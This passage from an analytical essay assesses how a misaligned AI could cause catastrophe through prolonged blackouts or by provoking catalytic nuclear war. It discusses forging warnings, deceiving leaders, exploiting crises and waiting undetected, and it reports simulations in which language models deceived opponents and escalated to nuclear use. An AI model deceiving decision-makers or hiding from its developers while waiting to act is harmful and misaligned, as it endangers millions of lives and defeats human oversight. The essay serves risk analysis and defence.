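A blackout would cut off the AI's grid electricity almost immediately, whereas a disease would shut the AI down only after enough workers had died or stayed at home. Backup generators could keep a data centre running until their fuel ran out. But the power stations would already have stopped, so they could not keep running without their operators as critics of the dependence argument expect.

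The AI would also leave alive the people who know how to repair the damage. After the Iberian blackout, engineers in Spain and Portugal were healthy, had most of their equipment and could start work at once. To cause a catastrophe, the AI's first attack would have to do more damage than such crews could repair before food and fuel ran out.

For the same reason, this route is very unlikely to cause extinction. Hundreds of millions of people live without electricity today, and many of them grow their own food. Collapse is a more realistic danger, particularly if a disease or war kept repair crews from working.

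An AI that had first moved to a data centre with its own power station could interfere with the repairs. But a building that kept running during a national blackout would be easy to find, and people could disconnect it by hand.

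## Provoking a war between nuclear states

If an AI provoked a nuclear war, people would carry out the destruction without further help from it, using missiles, trained crews and strike plans that governments already have. By contrast, an AI that wanted to cause an epidemic would need somebody to make the pathogen, and one that wanted to cause a long blackout would have to break into many companies' systems.

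People can decide to stop fighting, but that is hard after the first attack. Suppose one government fires missiles at another because of a forged message and discovers the forgery an hour later. The missiles have landed by then, and the country they hit has a real reason to strike back, so the forgery only has to go undetected until the first attack.

### Catalytic war

A catalytic war is one that a third party sets off. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, listed it in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* as one of the ways a nuclear war could start, along with accident, miscalculation and deliberate choice. Kobe (1962) devoted an academic article to the idea, *A theory of catalytic war*.

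In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the political scientist James Johnson explains that Cold War strategists mainly feared that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. That never happened. Many people dismissed the idea that terrorists could provoke such a war, because terrorists were unlikely to get a nuclear weapon.

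In *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, Johnson (2021) argues that a third party may no longer need a weapon to provoke a war between two nuclear states, because it could instead manipulate the information they have about each other. In one of his fictional scenarios, an attacker deceives both states at once, so that each blames the other.

His best real example is from 2016, when a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defence ministry then said the story was fictitious, which was enough to clear up the mistake. So a crude forgery can provoke a minister into making a public threat, but a threat on Twitter is much less serious than an order to launch.

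Johnson's scenarios show how a catalytic war could start, but they don't show how likely one is. He accepts that the scenarios could end differently if somebody traced the forgery in time or the two governments reassured each other privately.

An AI that depends on people could not count on surviving a war it provoked between the United States and China, which would threaten its electricity and its supply of chips. A war between India and Pakistan might leave American data centres running, so the AI's dependence would deter it less from provoking that one. But that war could also spread beyond the region, and the AI could do little to stop it from spreading.

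### Leaders, warnings and weapons

An AI might deceive the leaders who decide whether to launch, corrupt the warning information they rely on, or remove people from the decision by taking control of the weapons itself.

The AI would have to defeat the safeguards governments designed to prevent unauthorized launches before it could take control of weapons. Vermeer's team at RAND thinks these safeguards are strict enough for now.

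An earlier RAND paper, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), is more relevant to warnings. It drew on workshops with experts on nuclear weapons and AI. Lohn warned that militaries may feel pressure to use AI before it is mature, and that an adversary may be able to subvert it. A misaligned AI could be that adversary, or it could be the system the military has installed.

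Experts disagree about whether AI would make warnings more or less reliable. According to Johnson, some think it would give officers a clearer picture and less information to sort through, while others expect new errors and weaknesses. The US Navy has reported being overwhelmed by data from its existing systems, so officers might welcome an AI that summarizes the data. But they might also trust it too much, which researchers call automation bias, and fail to recognize false alarms or real attacks.

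Deceiving leaders is the hardest of the three to prevent with technical safeguards, because leaders get information from many sources outside the nuclear system. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), the 2018 RAND paper also emphasized human error, and its concern was that computers could lead people into devastating decisions.

Persuading a head of government to start a nuclear war would be very difficult. The agents in the AI Security Institute's test failed to persuade even one software maintainer to accept their code. A leader would also have advisers, intelligence agencies and usually a way to contact the other side.

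### Why the same lie works better in a crisis

How far a false warning changes a leader's mind depends on what the leader already believes. Let *p* be the leader's estimate, before the warning arrives, of the chance that an attack is under way. Let *L* be how many times likelier the warning is if the attack is real than if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives the new estimate:

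*L p* / (*L p* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose the warning is strong evidence, with an *L* of 100. On a quiet day, the leader might put the chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000, and the warning would raise it to only about 1%. In a crisis, the leader might put the chance at 1 in 20, and the same warning would raise it to about 84%.

A second source can undo much of the warning's effect. Suppose the country also has radar that would miss a real attack one time in 20, and it shows nothing. The leader's estimate of the chance that an attack is under way should fall, in the crisis, from 84% to about 21%. This works only if the radar is independent of the source of the warning. If one AI processes both, it could make them agree.

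Knowing about forgeries also helps the leader. If AI makes convincing false warnings ten times as common, *L* falls from 100 to 10, and their estimate in the crisis rises to only about 34%. But a leader who distrusts every recording and message may also distrust a truthful denial from the other side.

Even a leader who is 84% sure doesn't have to launch. If the country has submarines that could retaliate after an attack, it loses much less by waiting than by starting a war over a false warning. Waiting is harder for a government that expects the first strike to destroy its weapons or kill its leaders. Johnson thinks the pressure to escalate could be greater in states with weaker command systems or safeguards, and names North Korea, Pakistan and India as possible examples.

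### What stopped earlier false alarms

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites appeared to detect five American missiles, as the World Economic Forum recounts. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm because ground radar had not confirmed the launches and he thought the United States would begin a nuclear war with far more than five missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

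Petrov's reasoning fits the formula well. Suppose only one real attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles. The warning would then be twice as likely with a real attack as without one, rather than 100 times as likely. Even an officer who put the chance of an attack at 1 in 20 before the warning should put it below 10% afterward.

Other false alarms ended in similar ways. In 1979, a training exercise simulating a Soviet attack appeared on live American warning computers, and officers called off the alert after satellites and radar showed no missiles. In 1995, Russian operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before they saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia. According to Johnson, the United States took a false report of an imminent Soviet attack seriously during the Cuban missile crisis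 because it had too few institutional checks.

During the false alarms of 1979, 1983 and 1995, people had time to compare the warning with other information, which didn't match it. This is good evidence that human checks can catch accidental errors. It is weaker evidence that they can catch deliberate deception, because none of these alarms was meant to deceive. The 1983 alarm, for example, came from sunlight reflecting off clouds. An AI that understood what officers expected to see could avoid some of the inconsistencies that showed the earlier alarms were false.

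The absence of a war also doesn't prove that each alarm was safe. If ten serious alarms each had a 26% chance of causing a war, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them would cause one. The real risk from each alarm was probably much lower, because most alarms never reached anyone who could order a launch, but the absence of a war isn't enough to establish that.

### Payne's simulated crises

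In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested how AI models behave when they play national leaders. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war.

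Sources differ on whether 95% of the games involved nuclear signalling or nuclear use. King's College London's release is headlined *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), but it quotes Payne as saying that 95% of games involved tactical nuclear use. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reports the figure as nuclear use.

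In the paper, both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In the same number of games, at least one side reached the level that Payne calls tactical use. In the one game without tactical use, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and never went beyond signalling.

Payne's category of tactical use includes every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike. Two of those actions, a threat against major cities and a final warning, don't involve firing anything. So 95% is an upper limit on the share of games with nuclear use. Payne mentions three occasions when a side threatened a strategic attack without the full consequences of nuclear war. If these came from three different games in which nobody used a nuclear weapon, the figure would fall to 17 games, or 81%.

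Random accidents could also raise a nuclear action by as many as three levels, so some strikes may have been unintended. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents escalated its less extreme choices.

Nuclear use was common by any measure, but the rules encouraged it because the side that escalated further gained territory, and territory decided who won. In several scenarios, the models were told that defeat would destroy their government or that striking first was the way to survive. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its appearances in games without a deadline and 100% of its appearances in games with one. No model chose any of the eight concessions, although the models sometimes reduced their level of violence.

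There were no human players for comparison, but Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

These games are weak evidence about whether an AI could deceive real leaders, because the models played the leaders themselves. They already had the authority to launch, whereas an AI provoking a catalytic war would have to get someone else to launch. The models did deceive their opponents. For example, 60% of Claude's actions at the higher nuclear levels went further than it had announced. But misleading another model about its own plans is different from convincing a suspicious human government that a third country is about to attack.

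The models also lost nothing outside the game when they started a nuclear war. An AI that knew its own power supply was at risk might behave differently, so the game can't test the dependence argument either.

The simulations are more useful as a warning about AI advisers. Payne told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that models already help shape human strategists' discussions. The US military used Claude during the raid on the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. An adviser that tends to recommend escalation could make a war more likely without deceiving anyone.

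### Will leaders let AI decide?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that governments are very unlikely to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, though many worries about AI and nuclear weapons assume that one eventually will. Political leaders don't want to give up the most important decision of their lives, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, holds the authority to launch.

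The essay also cites law and military practice. A US defence law for 2025 calls for keeping a human involved in nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military found none about using AI for nuclear decisions. Armies mostly want AI for problems such as finding moving targets, whereas nuclear weapons are generally meant for large targets chosen in advance.

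This is a strong case against expecting governments to delegate launch decisions soon. It is less convincing about all future governments, since a country that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might want a system that could retaliate without them. More importantly, a catalytic war doesn't require delegation, only a human leader who decides to launch for the wrong reason.

An AI Frontiers essay also argues that AI is making human mistakes more likely. It describes an arms race in which each country feels less secure as its rivals spend more. Governments may exaggerate a rival's AI capabilities because these are harder to count than ships or missiles. False information is another danger, and American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images online and shared them.

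Shorter decision times could make all of this worse. AI Frontiers reports that leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming attack and consider a response. New weapons that glide and manoeuvre towards their targets could cut this to less than ten minutes, because sensors detect them later. If each independent check took four minutes, a leader could make five checks in 20 minutes but only two in eight.

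People also tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, advisers proposed some of the most dangerous American options in the early days and then had time to reject them. An AI trying to start a war would be more likely to succeed if leaders had to act on their first impressions.

### How many people would die?

The number of deaths depends mainly on which countries fight and how much smoke from burning cities reaches the upper atmosphere, where it could block sunlight for years. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated the direct deaths and the deaths from hunger by the end of the second year after the war in a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*.

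| War | Smoke | Direct deaths | Deaths from hunger |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Most of the deaths in each case are from hunger, many of them in countries that took no part in the war. The researchers assumed that countries would stop trading food, and they left out new sources of food. New sources would save many people, and so would trade if some countries had food to spare. But the researchers also assumed that each country would ration its food to keep as many people as possible alive, which a government might not manage after a nuclear war.

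Scientists disagree most about the smoke. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a war in which India and Pakistan used 100 small weapons. They found that most of the smoke would stay low enough for rain to wash it out, so the effect on the climate would be small. Robock and others replied that the simulated area had too little to burn and that Reisner's team had stopped the fire simulation too early.

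A later study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that the effect on the climate depended on the amount of fuel. With little to burn, the smoke stayed low and soon disappeared, but with much more, enough of it rose to cool the planet for years. Nobody can settle this by experiment, and modern cities differ from the wooden ones that burned in the Second World War.

This dispute matters a great deal for the largest estimates but less for whether an AI could cause a global catastrophe. A war between the United States and Russia that directly killed 360 million people would be a global catastrophe even if the climate barely changed. Collapse would be more likely if harvests also failed, though RAND expects some people to survive even then.

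The smoke also affects what a calculating AI would risk. If Reisner is right, a regional war might leave most of the world's power stations and chip factories working and their staff alive. But if Xia is right, famine could reach those workers even far from any missile strike.

### How much could an AI add to a crisis?

A false warning is much more persuasive in a crisis, so an AI would probably have to wait for people to start one. Those people would be partly responsible for any war that followed. Suppose a crisis already has a 2% chance of ending in nuclear war, and the AI's interference raises this to 4%. If such a war would kill 100 million people, that two-point increase adds two million expected deaths.

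The effect would probably be small in most cases, because leaders in a crisis already receive plenty of false reports and their intelligence agencies look for deception. Leaders also know that the other side can retaliate, so they have reason to doubt any message in favor of striking first. The 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan involved a terrorist attack, implicit nuclear threats and false claims on social media. Johnson thinks it came dangerously close to disaster, but neither country used a nuclear weapon.

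Johnson argues that leaders in a crisis are quicker to assume the worst and less careful about finding out who is responsible for an attack. That is plausible, but his examples don't show how much difference another forgery would make. An AI would probably increase the risk of war most if the two countries had only minutes to decide, feared losing their weapons and had no trusted way to talk to each other.

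An AI that waited for such a crisis could be discovered or replaced first. If one occurred every ten years on average, an AI that ran for a year would have only about a 10% chance of seeing it. But waiting would require little activity, so its developers might not notice anything. A newer model with the same aim could also continue the wait.

An AI that already advised a government would be much more dangerous than one posting forged videos from outside. It would know what the leaders believed and could leave out the report that would have made them hesitate. Governments can reduce this risk by not using the same AI to process satellite warnings, radar data and messages from the rival state.
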